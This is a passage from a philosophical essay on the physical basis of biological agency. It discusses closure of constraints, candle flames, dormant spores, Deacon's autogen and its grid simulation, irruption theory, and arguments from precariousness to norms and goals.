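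Suppose someone destroys all the lipid-making enzymes in a cell's membrane. At first very little happens, because the membrane and the pumps are still there. Then the membrane deteriorates as it loses lipids, new pumps fold badly, and soon the cell cannot install new enzymes even though its ribosomes are still making them. If the pumps are lost first, the enzymes already in the membrane wear out without replacement, and the cell stops making lipids. Whichever part is lost first, the damage spreads to the parts needed to replace it. A car without its spark plugs also stops, but its pistons are undamaged, and new plugs will start it again.

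A pump that brought in amino acids would not close this set. Ribosomes have to join the amino acids to make the enzyme, so the enzyme would depend on the pump only indirectly.

The example also illustrates a general result about timescales. Suppose the enzyme finishes a lipid in 0.01 seconds, a pump protein folds in the membrane in 1 second, and the pump takes 60 seconds to insert an enzyme. For each constraint, subtract the timescale of the process that produces it from the timescale at which it acts:

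- enzyme: 0.01 − 60 = −59.99
- membrane: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99
- pump: 60 − 1 = 59

The differences add up to zero, because each timescale appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Unless all the timescales are equal, at least one difference must be positive and another negative. So a closed loop needs some constraints that act faster than the process that makes them, and some that act more slowly. The slow ones last only if the fast process keeps running, just as the membrane here lasts only with a steady supply of lipids.

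In a real cell these three constraints would not count as closed by themselves, because they also depend on ribosomes, genes and much else. Montévil and Mossio reserve the term "closure" for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for instance, but only the whole set of organs is closed.

### The candle flame

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, the philosopher Bickhard describes how a candle flame helps to keep itself going. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the air it sets moving brings in oxygen and carries away waste. He calls such a system *self-maintenant*. When the wax runs out, though, the flame has no other way to keep burning.

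A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. Bickhard calls a system like this *recursively self-maintenant* because it can switch between ways of maintaining itself as conditions change. Such a system has to detect the change somehow, and it needs machinery that stays the same while it switches. A candle flame has no way to detect changes and no such machinery. This may be part of the reason why, as *Living systems* observes, nobody says that a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence.

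However, a system can switch between ways of maintaining itself without rebuilding its own parts. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) discusses the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which balances supply and demand to keep the grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity from that grid and has generators on site in case the grid fails. It therefore helps to maintain its own power supply and can change how it does so. But it makes none of its own transistors or wires, and it could carry on as before if the power went off and came back.

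It is hard to say whether the flame is closed. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) said that it was. They defined closure more loosely, as a circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that generate it, a definition that also includes hurricanes and Bénard cells. They argued that flames lack differentiation, because all their ingredients contribute to a single pattern. A cell makes distinct parts, such as a membrane and DNA, that contribute in different ways.

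The 2015 definition requires at least two constraints, and it isn't obvious that a flame has them. The hot gas vaporises wax only by giving it heat, and Montévil and Mossio don't count anything as a constraint if it loses energy to the process it influences, even if another process replaces that energy. The wick is a constraint, but the flame did not make it.

The best candidate is the cup of solid wax that holds the molten pool. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle that air rising towards the flame cools the candle's edge, so the rim stays solid while the middle melts. The cup keeps the flame supplied with wax, and the flame keeps the air rising. If the pattern of air flow counts as a constraint, the cup and the air flow depend on each other.

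The wax has to climb the wick, vaporise and burn before it moves any air. If these count as separate steps, the air flow depends on the cup only indirectly and the set is not closed. But Montévil and Mossio allow several steps to be grouped into one process when the detail does not matter. If these steps are grouped, the dependence becomes direct and the flame is closed. The definitions do not clearly settle which description is right.

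### The water cycle

Each stage of the water cycle depends on the others, and Mossio and Bich report that the philosopher Georg Toepfer counts such circular systems as teleological.

Mossio and Bich answer that the water cycle is a cycle but not a closure. A cloud becomes rain and the rain becomes part of a river, so each stage is used up in making the next. An enzyme, by contrast, doesn't turn into the membrane whose lipids it makes. The main things directing the water are the shape of the land and the heat of the sun, which the cycle does not produce. For Nave, the difference is that activity depends on activity in the water cycle, as in the grid's control centre, while in a cell the existence of the parts also depends on activity.

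The answer works for clouds and rain, but less well for riverbeds. A bed directs the water for years without changing much, but over centuries the water cuts the bed. The upper bed also determines how water and sediment arrive further down, and when the lower bed deepens, the steeper drop makes the river cut back upstream. Two stretches of riverbed might therefore pass as constraints that depend on each other. Nave's contrast handles this case better than the distinction between cycles and closures does, because a riverbed can last without the river, as dry valleys do for thousands of years.

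*Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* agrees that no single cycle of this kind is closed, but argues that the Earth's biogeochemical cycles are closed as a group. Each cycle keeps a different element flowing, and can do so only while the others are working. If that is right, closure is not sufficient for agency unless the planet is an agent. One could object that organisms run much of these cycles, so the closure might belong to the organisms rather than the planet.

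### The dormant spore

A bacterial spore poses the opposite problem. It contains DNA, ribosomes, enzymes and a membrane, which would form a closed set if they were working, but for years almost nothing in it happens. It can't repair its DNA, so damage accumulates. When food and water return, the spore takes up water within minutes, and its enzymes repair the damage and start building new parts.

Montévil and Mossio say that closure can be seen only over a period long enough to include the slowest of the relevant processes. For an adult mammal, that can be a large part of its life, because bone renews itself slowly. A spore therefore counts as closed if the period includes its revival. But they also say that if closure holds over one long enough period, it holds over any other period of the same length in the system's life. A day should be long enough for a bacterium that divides every hour,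 yet during a day in the middle of dormancy, no part rebuilds any other.

One solution is to say that a dormant spore is not closed and becomes closed again when it revives. It would then stop being a self-maintaining system for years without dying, which is odd but not contradictory. A better solution is to treat closure as a capacity, so that a spore is closed if its parts would rebuild one another given food and water. This matches how Kauffman's definition handled the spore. However, a spore that never finds food then counts as closed although it will never rebuild anything.

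The spore also weakens Nave's contrast between cells and machines, which relies on a cell's structure disintegrating when its activity stops. A spore takes years or decades to disintegrate, and an unpowered computer may not last much longer. The remaining difference is that the revived spore can replace its damaged parts and the computer cannot.

### Who chooses the timescale?

Something is a constraint only at a particular timescale, but the definitions limit how far an observer can create or remove closure by choosing a different one. Once the observer has picked a process, they have to measure its timescale. For example, if a reaction settles down in proportion to e^(−t/τ), then τ is a property of the reaction, and one chemist can correct another's mistaken value.

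Observers have more freedom in choosing the process, as the candle flame example showed. Montévil and Mossio say that biologists can treat all the proteins that help another protein fold as one constraint, or list them separately. Two careful observers could therefore count different numbers of constraints in the same system, and sometimes disagree about whether it is closed.

The boundary is less of a problem, because the closed set of constraints determines what belongs to the system, and nobody has to choose a boundary before looking for closure inside it. The boundary's location is still uncertain, since nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism and new discoveries can change where the boundary is drawn.

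According to *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, the philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure applies to many simple systems that are not alive. One example is a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it, and so persists because of its own effects. The 2015 definitions can exclude this case because the gas does not make or renew the hole in the pipe, but only stops people from closing it.

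*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* replies more generally that closure is a way of building models, not a definition of life or function. A model that covers every organism will be imprecise about each of them, and biologists should judge it by how well it guides their experiments. This is a good defence of closure as a tool for biologists, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use closure to decide what is an agent, because a tool can be useful in biology and still classify candles wrongly.

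### Degrees, partners and parasites

By definition a set of constraints is either closed or not, but some living things seem more tightly organised than others. Montévil and Mossio suggest measuring how tightly a system is organised by counting dependencies. For a volume V, K(V) is the number of dependencies within V that belong to the closed set. If V starts small inside a cell and grows, K rises quickly until V takes in the whole cell, then levels off. K rises again if V reaches a second cell.

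Suppose two cells each contain 500 dependencies and share two more. As the volume expands, K goes from 0 to 500, stays there across the gap, climbs to 1,000 and ends at 1,002. The flat stretch marks the boundary between the cells, and the small number of shared dependencies shows that they are only loosely joined. Montévil and Mossio expect a film of bacteria to be less integrated than a single bacterium. They call the method preliminary. It also has the counting problem, since listing the folding proteins separately gives a higher K than grouping them.

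The measure is meant for organisms that cannot live without each other. Aphids depend on bacteria inside their cells for amino acids that are scarce in plant sap, and the bacteria have lost many of the genes they would need to live alone. If such partners depend on each other directly, the largest closed set includes both, and strictly speaking neither is closed alone. Counting dependencies still separates them, because each has far more dependencies within itself than with its partner. Looser partnerships do not have this problem. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone depends on the hunters only indirectly, because the food is cooked after the hunt and before anyone eats it.

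Each cell in an animal has its own closed set of constraints, and so does the animal as a whole. This raises the question of whether a single cell is also one of the animal's constraints. Montévil and Mossio argue that it usually isn't, because one cell makes too little difference to the animal's processes. The animal's set instead includes tissues, such as the wall of a blood vessel, which many cells form together.

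Most parasites are easy to classify. A tapeworm depends on its host but does nothing the host depends on, so its constraints are outside the host's set. Bickhard similarly defines functions relative to a system, so a parasite's heart is useful to the parasite but harmful to the host.

Parasites that make their hosts depend on them are harder cases. The F plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in some *E. coli*, carries genes for a toxin and an antidote. The toxin disables an enzyme that the cell needs to copy its DNA, and the antidote restores it. The antidote breaks down faster than the toxin, so if a cell loses the plasmid, the remaining toxin soon poisons it. The cell copies the plasmid, and the plasmid's antidote keeps one of the cell's enzymes working, so the plasmid seems to belong to the closed set. Yet the cell needs the antidote only because the plasmid also makes the toxin. Closure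 shows that the parts now depend on one another, but not whether the cell would have been better off without one of them.

### Closure through time

Montévil and Mossio describe closure by treating the whole network of dependencies as a single block, without reference to time. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that this leaves out something essential, because constraints act, decay and get rebuilt at different times, and they try to include time in the description.

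The starting point is the *fabrication–assembly systems*, or (F, A)-systems, that the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr described in 2021. They were meant to replace Rosen's model of an organism, which had proved very hard to match with real biochemistry. Fabrication chemically joins small molecules into long chains, as ribosomes do with amino acids. Assembly folds these chains and fits them together into working parts. Chains fold correctly only in surroundings with suitable acidity and salt concentrations, which membrane proteins maintain by moving ions in and out. Those proteins are themselves products of fabrication and assembly, which closes the loop.

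Hofmeyr also gave a separate role to the sequences in DNA and RNA. If every enzyme needed another enzyme to specify it, the explanation would never end. In his model, a ribosome can make any protein, and the sequence determines which one.

A constraint has to last at least until its replacement arrives. A typical messenger RNA in *E. coli* lasts only a few minutes, so a cell that stopped copying its genes for an hour would have almost no instructions left for making proteins. A diagram of what depends on what would look the same for this cell as for a healthy one, because it leaves out time. The condition also helps explain the spore, whose parts decay so slowly that they can go years without being replaced.

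López-Díaz and Gershenson give each relation in the (F, A)-system its own timescale, then redescribe the system as a network of probabilities that change with its history. By deleting relations one at a time, they obtain weaker kinds of organisation, down to simple networks of reactions. They say that a diagram can only suggest which part does what, and that experimenters have to check this by intervening in a real system. For closure, that would mean disabling a part and measuring which others are no longer replaced, and how soon.

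López-Díaz and Gershenson also claim that closure, once it unfolds in time, gives rise to a primitive form of anticipation. Replacing parts before they fail isn't enough to show anticipation, because a cell could do that by making every part at a constant rate, whatever was happening around it. But their model also includes sensing and response. On their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. To be an agent, it must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings according to what may happen next. A cell that rebuilt itself in a drop of broth without sensing anything would be autonomous but not an agent.

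## Deacon's autogen, a thought experiment in chemistry

Even the simplest bacterium depends on thousands of linked molecular interactions, so it is hard to say which of them matter for agency. Since 2006 Terrence Deacon has approached the problem by imagining the simplest chemical system that could preserve itself, which he calls an *autogen*. García-Valdecasas and Deacon present it as a proof of principle that purpose can arise from ordinary chemistry.

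Deacon modelled the autogen on a virus, but an autogen needs no host. A polio virus is a protein shell around a strand of RNA. An autogen has to make its own parts, so its shell contains catalysts instead.

### The cycle

Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon, in *Exploring Constraint*, describe an autogen with seven kinds of molecule and two reactions:

A + B → C, with F as the catalyst

D + E → F + G, with C as the catalyst

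C and F each speed up the production of the other, which is *reciprocal catalysis*. The by-product, G, sticks to other molecules of G and forms a closed shell. This is *self-assembly*, which is also how virus shells form. The cycle goes like this:

1. C and F meet a supply of A, B, D and E, and the numbers of both catalysts grow rapidly.
2. G builds up where catalysis is fastest and begins to form a shell there.
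3. The shell closes with some of the catalysts inside.
4. Catalysis stops, because no new ingredients can get in. The autogen is now dormant and can stay so indefinitely.
5. Something breaks the shell, such as the jostling of warm molecules. If there are ingredients nearby, the catalysts start working again.
6. New G repairs the shell. If the contents have scattered into separate groups, two or more autogens may form in place of one.

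Either process would soon stop without the other:

| Process | How it runs down alone | What it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal catalysis | uses up its ingredients while the catalysts drift apart | something that keeps the catalysts together | plenty of G in one place |
| Self-assembly | uses up the G nearby | a local supply of G | a barrier that stops catalysts drifting away |

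The catalysts have to be close together mainly because G forms a shell only where it is concentrated. If the ingredients were plentiful everywhere, scattered catalysts would go on producing each other, because F acts on A and B, not on C.

In *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi explain why they did not start from a cell. A growing cell has to let in food, let out waste and enlarge its membrane at the right rate. Doubling its volume, for example, takes about 59 per cent more surface. All this requires regulation, which is what they are trying to explain, so they start from a shell that simply closes and doesn't need it.

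They also say that the autogen completes a work cycle in Kauffman's sense, because it ends up ready to repeat the same steps. The work it does is harder to identify, since catalysts only speed up reactions that are already spontaneous, and the shell assembles spontaneously too. Even if the free energy of D and E drives the build-up of G in one place, that isn't enough to show that the autogen does work. We wouldn't say that a dissolving sugar cube does work, though it also makes the tea around it sweeter than the rest.

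### A simulation on a hundred squares

Chemists have often observed both of the autogen's component processes, but nobody appears to have combined them into an autogen in a laboratory. Leijnen and colleagues call it a theoretical proposal that still needs experimental validation. As a step towards that, they simulated it on a 10-by-10 grid.

At each step, a particle has a one-in-ten chance of moving to a neighbouring square, and particles on the same square can react. In the main experiment, A and B on the same square joined with a probability of about 0.25 per cent if no F was there, 22 per cent with one F and 51 per cent with two. Particles of G form clumps, which can hold C and F and release them when the clump loses a particle. The experimenters measured how evenly G was spread over the squares:

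H = −(1/log₂ 100) Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all G on square i. H is 1 if G is spread evenly and 0 if it is all on one square, so a lower H means more order.

The experimenters let the system run for 1,000 steps, made the clumps more fragile, then ran it for another 4,000. For comparison, they ran a version with no catalysts, in which the computer added G to random squares at the same rate. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

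At first, a clump of ten had about a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a particle at each step. If the chance stayed that low, the unlinked system was the more ordered of the two. When the experimenters raised it to 28 per cent, G stayed clustered in the linked system, while most of it scattered in the unlinked one. At 83 per cent, clumps fell apart even in the linked system. So the link between the processes helped only when clumps were moderately fragile.

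In the comparison, removing the catalysts left clumps with nothing to hold, but it also made G appear at random instead of near earlier reactions. Local production might keep G clustered even if clumps held no catalysts. A version in which catalysis produces G but clumps cannot hold C or F could separate the two effects.

A further experiment partly deals with this. It gave each new clump a random capacity of one to five catalysts. Capacity did not directly affect how easily a clump broke, yet clumps with more capacity grew larger on average. The spread of capacities, on a scale where 1 means all five capacities are equally common, was 0.649 in the linked system and 0.995 in the unlinked one. Holding catalysts therefore seems to help a clump last. New clumps get their capacity at random instead of inheriting it, so this is not yet evolution. The simulation also leaves out energy and heat,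 so it cannot show whether an autogen does any work.

### The hologenic constraint

An autogen can replace all its molecules over several rounds of damage and repair, but according to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, the relation between its two processes lasts. Each process supplies the conditions that the other needs and keeps it from running down. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this relation the *hologenic constraint*. It limits how the two processes can unfold together, unlike the shell, which limits where particular molecules can go.

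They describe the hologenic constraint as neither chemical nor molecular, which makes it sound more mysterious than it is. The constraint is a way the parts are arranged, much as a knot is a way a rope is arranged. The two processes depend on each other because catalysis produces G and the shell consists of G. If G lost its stickiness, the constraint would disappear.

In *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon placed systems like the autogen at the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, ordinary thermodynamic processes even out differences and so eliminate constraints. At the second, self-organising processes such as convection generate constraints but tend to use up the conditions they depend on. At the third, *teleodynamic* processes preserve constraints, because they consist of self-organising processes that stop one another from running down. The autogen is meant to be a minimal example of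 a teleodynamic system.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that agency needs such a foundation. An animal's goals come from its bodily needs, and those needs come from natural selection. But natural selection works only on things that already survive and reproduce, so it cannot explain how the first of them arose. Hamidi and Deacon think the autogen ends this regress because its standard of success is whether it persists despite the second law of thermodynamics. They contrast it with AI systems trained by reward, whose standards of success come from an engineer.

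### From preserving itself to aiming at itself

García-Valdecasas and Deacon's argument that an autogen has a goal goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether closed or broken, an autogen has a disposition to return to one general form, a closed shell with catalysts inside.
2. After a break, the chemistry it sets off counters the tendency of its parts to drift apart.
3. If the repair succeeds, the system has the same disposition as before. If it fails, the disposition is lost.
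4. The disposition therefore has its own persistence as its target and is its own beneficiary.
5. Since it imposes the same general form on new molecules, it also represents that form.

Chemists could check the first three steps if they had an autogen to study. The fourth differs in kind because it moves from what the autogen does to what its activity is for.

Crystals show why that move needs support. A chipped alum crystal in a strong alum solution grows fastest at the chip until its flat faces return, and it can then repair itself again. Hardly anyone would say that it aims to preserve this ability.

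García-Valdecasas and Deacon reply, as they do about other self-organising systems, that a crystal does no work to counter a disturbance. The autogen doesn't clearly do better, since its repair also begins after something has broken the shell. A better reply is that a crystal takes ready-made molecules from the solution, while an autogen makes its own. This difference makes the autogen much more like an organism, but it still concerns how the two preserve themselves.

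Deacon and colleagues also take the autogen's ability to fail as evidence that it has a target. A mere constraint, they say, can be present or absent but cannot succeed or fail. They compare the autogen's closed form to a thermostat's set point, though one that nobody chose. If the shell breaks where there are no ingredients, the system never returns to that set point.

But a marble in a shallow bowl returns to the bottom after a gentle push and rolls out after a hard one, and it hasn't failed at anything. The marble did not make the bowl, whereas an autogen rebuilds what allows it to recover. Someone who thinks this is enough for a minimal goal can accept the fourth step as a definition, but anyone who thinks a goal requires more has been given no reason to accept it.

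It is also unclear which entity benefits. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the hologenic constraint picks out both each closed autogen and its lineage, but the two can have different interests. A shell that breaks easily puts the individual autogen at risk, but it may also lead to more copies.

### Is the vocabulary a metaphor?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the autogen has a minimal kind of memory, because it keeps its form while its molecules change. They say it also discriminates, because it repairs itself when broken and does nothing when whole. They use "representation" as molecular biologists do when they say that a stretch of DNA represents a protein, without implying a mind. They answer the charge that this is metaphor by arguing that the repair corresponds to a real change in the autogen's relation to its surroundings, so it literally "re-presents" that change.

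The comparison with DNA weakens the argument here. A cell's DNA is separate from its proteins, so a protein can fail to match its gene, but a basic autogen has no separate record of its form that a new catalyst could fail to match. If a slightly different catalyst gets into the cycle and works well enough, the autogen has a new form.

"Memory" is an even weaker term. Deacon and colleagues say that a snow crystal's structure is in many respects a form of memory, because it reflects the conditions the crystal fell through, but that the crystal cannot reuse this record, whereas an autogen can reuse its own. If so, reuse sets the autogen apart, and the word "memory" adds little.

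### The trouble with a dormant agent

A closed autogen does nothing, and it opens only when something outside breaks it. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, object that Deacon has replaced one extreme with another. Maximum entropy production would make a system dissipate energy as fast as it can, while an autogen tends towards not dissipating any. Organisms instead adjust how fast they dissipate energy.

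García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that the autogen does not start any actions, and say that its simplicity makes it easier to see which features matter. But its inertness is a problem for their distinction between target states and terminal states (those in which no further spontaneous change is possible). The closed autogen seems to be in both as long as its shell holds. It is still out of equilibrium with its surroundings because its catalysts have not spread out, but the same is true of sugar in a sealed jar.

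Hamidi and Deacon say that the autogen at rest is a self-maintaining state marked by sustained entropy production. This is hard to reconcile with a sealed shell in which catalysis has stopped. A dormant spore is almost as inactive as a resting autogen, but when it revives it feeds, grows and may swim, whereas a revived autogen only rebuilds itself until it is dormant again.

### Shells that respond to their surroundings

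A basic autogen is as likely to break where there are no ingredients as where there are plenty. Deacon and colleagues describe an improved version in which ingredient molecules stick loosely to the outside of the shell and weaken it, so the shell tends to open where repair and copying are likely to succeed.

Suppose an autogen spends half its time in places with ingredients. If its shell breaks equally often everywhere, half of the breaks happen where it can recover. If the shell is nine times as likely to break in places with ingredients as elsewhere, nine-tenths of the breaks happen where it can recover. Autogens with such shells would leave more copies, so natural selection would favour them.

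Deacon and colleagues say that the bound molecules carry information about the surroundings and that the weakening of the shell interprets it. The coating on some pills responds to conditions in a similar way, surviving stomach acid and dissolving in the intestine. But the coating does nothing to preserve the pill, while the autogen's response helps to preserve the autogen. This version is therefore a better candidate for an agent than the basic one, though it still cannot move towards ingredients or do anything about a shortage.

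They also sketch a version with a separate record, which they call fanciful:

1. The autogen makes nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. These capture energy from pyrophosphate in the surroundings and use it to drive reactions that would otherwise be very unlikely.
2. When the shell closes, the nucleotides link up into a chain in random order.
3. Catalysts stick to the parts of the chain that they happen to fit.
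4. When the shell opens, catalysts that were next to each other tend to come off at about the same time, so they are more likely to take part in reactions together.
5. Chains that bring the right catalysts together reduce wasteful side reactions, and selection favours them.

This version has driven reactions, which the basic autogen seems to lack, and a record separate from the catalysts it organises. It also reverses the usual account of life's origin, because the system that uses the record exists before the record. But Deacon and colleagues assume that the chain can be copied with small variations, which is one of the hardest things for any theory of life's origin to explain.

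### Must a goal make a measurable difference?

Froese and colleagues have a further objection, which would apply to any version of the autogen. Their *participation criterion*, which they also apply to maximum entropy production, requires end-directed behaviour to be measurably different, at least in principle, from behaviour without ends. They add that the difference must not come from physical factors that are already fully explained.

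They illustrate the problem with Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If the processes in Sid's brain are enough to explain the climb, his desire seems to play no part in causing it. Likewise, if the chemistry of catalysts and shells explains everything an autogen does, it makes no difference whether the autogen also has a goal. They conclude that the autogen fails the criterion.

Deacon could reply that having a goal is the same thing as having this kind of organisation. Having a goal would then make a measurable difference, since the same molecules would not repair themselves without the link between the processes. Froese and colleagues reject such replies as one step from saying that goals do not exist. But the same reasoning would imply that temperature has no effects. The motion of a hot pan's molecules fully explains why it burns someone's hand, yet the pan's heat still causes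 the burn, because the heat consists in that motion.

The criterion is therefore too strong as a general test, but it shows what is wrong with the fourth step of García-Valdecasas and Deacon's argument. An autogen that aims to persist would behave exactly like one that merely tends to persist, so no experiment on autogens could establish that step.

### Irruption theory

Froese and colleagues prefer a theory on which goals do make a difference of their own. *Irruption theory* starts from three axioms:

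- An agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the physical basis of its behaviour.
- Nobody can measure how they do so.
- The physical basis of an agent's behaviour therefore does not fully determine that behaviour.

From the outside, the effect of a goal would look like noise. In the theory, these unpredictable changes are called *irruptions*. According to the theory, living systems amplify tiny irruptions into large fluctuations and are organised to respond to these fluctuations in ways that suit their goals. When Sid sets off up the hill because he wants to, his brain activity should become harder to predict from its earlier physical state.

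The theory's prediction about entropy has changed. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, an earlier version of the argument, Froese and colleagues predicted that end-directedness speeds up entropy production, though they also suggested that irruptions could slow energy dissipation, for example by making work–constraint cycles less efficient. The later version predicts a rise in the *entropy rate*, which measures how uncertain the next observation is, given all the earlier ones. A fair coin has an entropy rate of one bit per toss, while a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails has a rate of zero.

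These are different quantities. A steady electric heater constantly produces entropy, but its output is completely predictable. An experiment could therefore support one prediction and count against the other.

As evidence, Froese and colleagues cite studies that link mental activity to *broken detailed balance* in the brain, which means that some changes of state happen more often in one direction than in reverse. These findings are more relevant to entropy production than to unpredictability. One would also expect them from any brain that uses energy to process sensory input, with or without irruptions.

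A serious drawback of the theory is that, by the second axiom, no experiment can trace unexplained variation in a brain to a goal. The variation might instead come from a physical cause that nobody has measured yet. Deacon holds that a good model should contain no unknown processes, and Froese and colleagues openly reject this rule.

The theory may also require new physics. Froese and colleagues point out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, even the whole earlier state of the universe does not determine the result of a measurement. But quantum mechanics still gives the probability of each result. If goals make a body fluctuate more than those probabilities allow, the laws of physics are different inside organisms, but it is hard to see what difference goals could make without changing the probabilities.

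Even if irruptions exist, noise alone would not make Sid go uphill rather than down. Froese and colleagues say that constraints inside and outside the body turn the noise into suitable behaviour. But then the constraints determine what Sid does, and his goal has as little effect as a goal had in the autogen.

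## From self-maintenance to goals and action

Self-maintenance alone is not enough for agency, because a cell could rebuild itself without responding to anything around it. Philosophers who derive agency from self-maintenance therefore also require that the system have standards by which its activity can go well or badly, and that it regulate its activity to meet them. Many of these philosophers think self-maintenance itself supplies the standards, because a self-maintaining system stops existing if its activity fails to keep it going.

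### The argument from precariousness

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of this idea in 1968. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism lasts only as long as its metabolism keeps replacing its material. For metabolism, Jonas wrote, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Barandiaran and colleagues call the organism's situation *precarious* and argue from it to norms and goals, roughly like this:

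1. An organism exists only through its own activity.
2. Some activities and surroundings therefore help it to continue, and others lead to its end.
3. Its activity can therefore succeed or fail for the organism itself, and not just in the eyes of an observer.
4. So there is something the organism ought to do, whatever it is in fact doing. In other words, it has norms.
5. An organism that acts to meet its norms has goals.

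The last step is mostly a matter of definition, since Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for the simplest agents.

The opening premise would be safer as the claim that an organism cannot continue indefinitely without activity of its own, since a newborn kitten also depends on its mother's activity and a dormant spore lasts for years with almost none. But this weaker claim is also true of a hurricane and arguably of a candle flame. Anyone who accepts the rest of the argument must therefore either accept that hurricanes have norms too or explain what organisms have that hurricanes lack.

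### What a model cell needs

The claim that some conditions help an organism to continue and others end it is a matter of cause and effect. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, made it precise with a very simple model cell. A is the concentration of all the molecules in the cell's metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. The metabolism turns food into more of itself and also decays:

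dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is growth, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. If F stays at 1.4, A settles at 7.57 in a cell that starts with A above 1.76, and falls to zero in a cell that starts lower. If F stays below about 1.1, every cell dies.

A cell with A = 1 where F = 1.4 grows at a rate of 0.7 and loses 1.075, so it is shrinking, and F would have to exceed 2.15 to stop this. Barandiaran and Egbert call such a state *precarious*, because the cell is alive but will die unless its surroundings change. A cell in a *viable* state will survive if nothing changes, while no change can save a cell in a *terminal* state, for example because its membrane can't let food in fast enough.

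For each precarious state, there is a smallest steady increase in food (F) that would rescue the cell in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call the set of these increases the *normative field*, and they count behaviour as *norm-following* if it changes F in the direction the field specifies. A cell can therefore follow the norm and still die. In one of their simulations, a cell moved broadly towards the food but too slowly, and starved. Another cell twice moved the wrong way and survived.

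The field in the model measures how much trouble a cell is in. This improves on an older picture in which an organism has to keep its temperature, water and other variables within fixed limits, and is either inside those limits or dead.

### Is a need a goal?

The equation shows what the cell needs to continue. A hurricane also preserves itself and needs warm water to continue, but that doesn't show that it ought to stay over warm water. To get from "this cell will end unless F rises" to "this cell ought to raise F", one has to assume that continuing is good for the cell or is what it aims at, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

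Barandiaran and Egbert recognise this as a version of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. They answer with Immanuel Kant's idea that norms come from the conditions that make something possible. If everybody lied all the time, for example, communication would be impossible, so truthfulness is a norm of communication. But this shows only what communication requires. It gives someone who wants communication to stop no reason to be truthful. Similarly, the cell's needs give it a reason to act only if its existence already matters.

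They also concede that norms are "virtual", which weakens the link between norms and action. On their account, norms are facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions. Nothing in the cell's present state specifies these facts, and they have no causal effect on what it does. But people usually cite a goal to explain an action, and a norm without effects cannot explain why a cell swims one way rather than another.

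Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* raises a broader objection, which concerns how goals explain behavior. A cheetah turns left because the gazelle has turned left, and it would have turned right if the gazelle had. Saying that the cheetah aims to catch the gazelle means that it would do whatever the catch required, within its abilities. Fulda argues that accounts based on self-maintenance show where agency fits into the physical world but do not capture this pattern. He proposes first identifying goals by the pattern, then using closure of constraints to explain how a physical system can produce it.

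This distinction helps explain why a hurricane has no goal, although it is precarious. A hurricane over cold water does not change its behaviour to find warm water, so it lacks the pattern. A guided missile has the pattern, but Fulda says its goal comes from its designers. On his view, then, precariousness alone never produces a goal, but it helps to show who or what a goal belongs to.

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, go further and object to the idea that norms can exist without a social practice. They draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that following a rule requires a difference between being right and merely seeming right. This difference exists for the model cell, since it starves if it moves away from food, however its sensors respond. But the cell has no way to treat a wrong turn as a mistake, so it can only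 conform to a norm or fail to, and the phrase "norm-following" suggests more than that.

### Salmon, bees and suicide

If an organism's basic goal is to exist, many organisms act against that goal. Sockeye salmon bound for Redfish Lake in Idaho stop feeding, swim about 1,450 kilometres upriver on stored energy and die within weeks of spawning. A honeybee that stings a person usually leaves its sting behind and dies. Some bacteria infected by a virus shut themselves down before it can multiply, which protects their neighbours. People run into burning buildings to save strangers, and some people end their own lives.

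Natural selection offers one solution. On the view that Barandiaran and Egbert associate with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a behaviour is adaptive if selection favoured it. Salmon that swam upriver left descendants, so swimming upriver is what a salmon is supposed to do. This view also accounts for the bee, but accepting it means abandoning the argument from precariousness, because the norm now comes from the fish's ancestors rather than from anything the fish stands to lose. It also does little to explain suicide.

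Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that do not come from metabolism. Habits and ways of life can sustain themselves too, since a habit lasts only if someone keeps practising it. Smoking persists through the cravings it causes, even though it harms the body. A firefighter might likewise risk death out of a commitment to never leave anyone behind. Years of acting on that commitment have strengthened it.

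This view can explain why people's goals conflict with their survival. But it gives one body many sets of norms and does not determine which are the person's own. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, has both the habit and the wish to be rid of it. Suicide also remains a problem for the view, because it ends a person's habits and commitments along with the body.

All these cases fit a weaker claim, that self-maintenance may explain why there is an individual for whom things can go well or badly, without determining what that individual pursues. A salmon, for example, has to keep itself alive for years before it can make the spawning migration that kills it. But if only the weaker claim holds, we can't infer what a particular action is for from the organism's precariousness.

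### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with a description that they hope is uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They derive three conditions from it, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

- *Individuality.* The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane.
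- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is the active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
- *Normativity.* The system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, so the interaction can fail.

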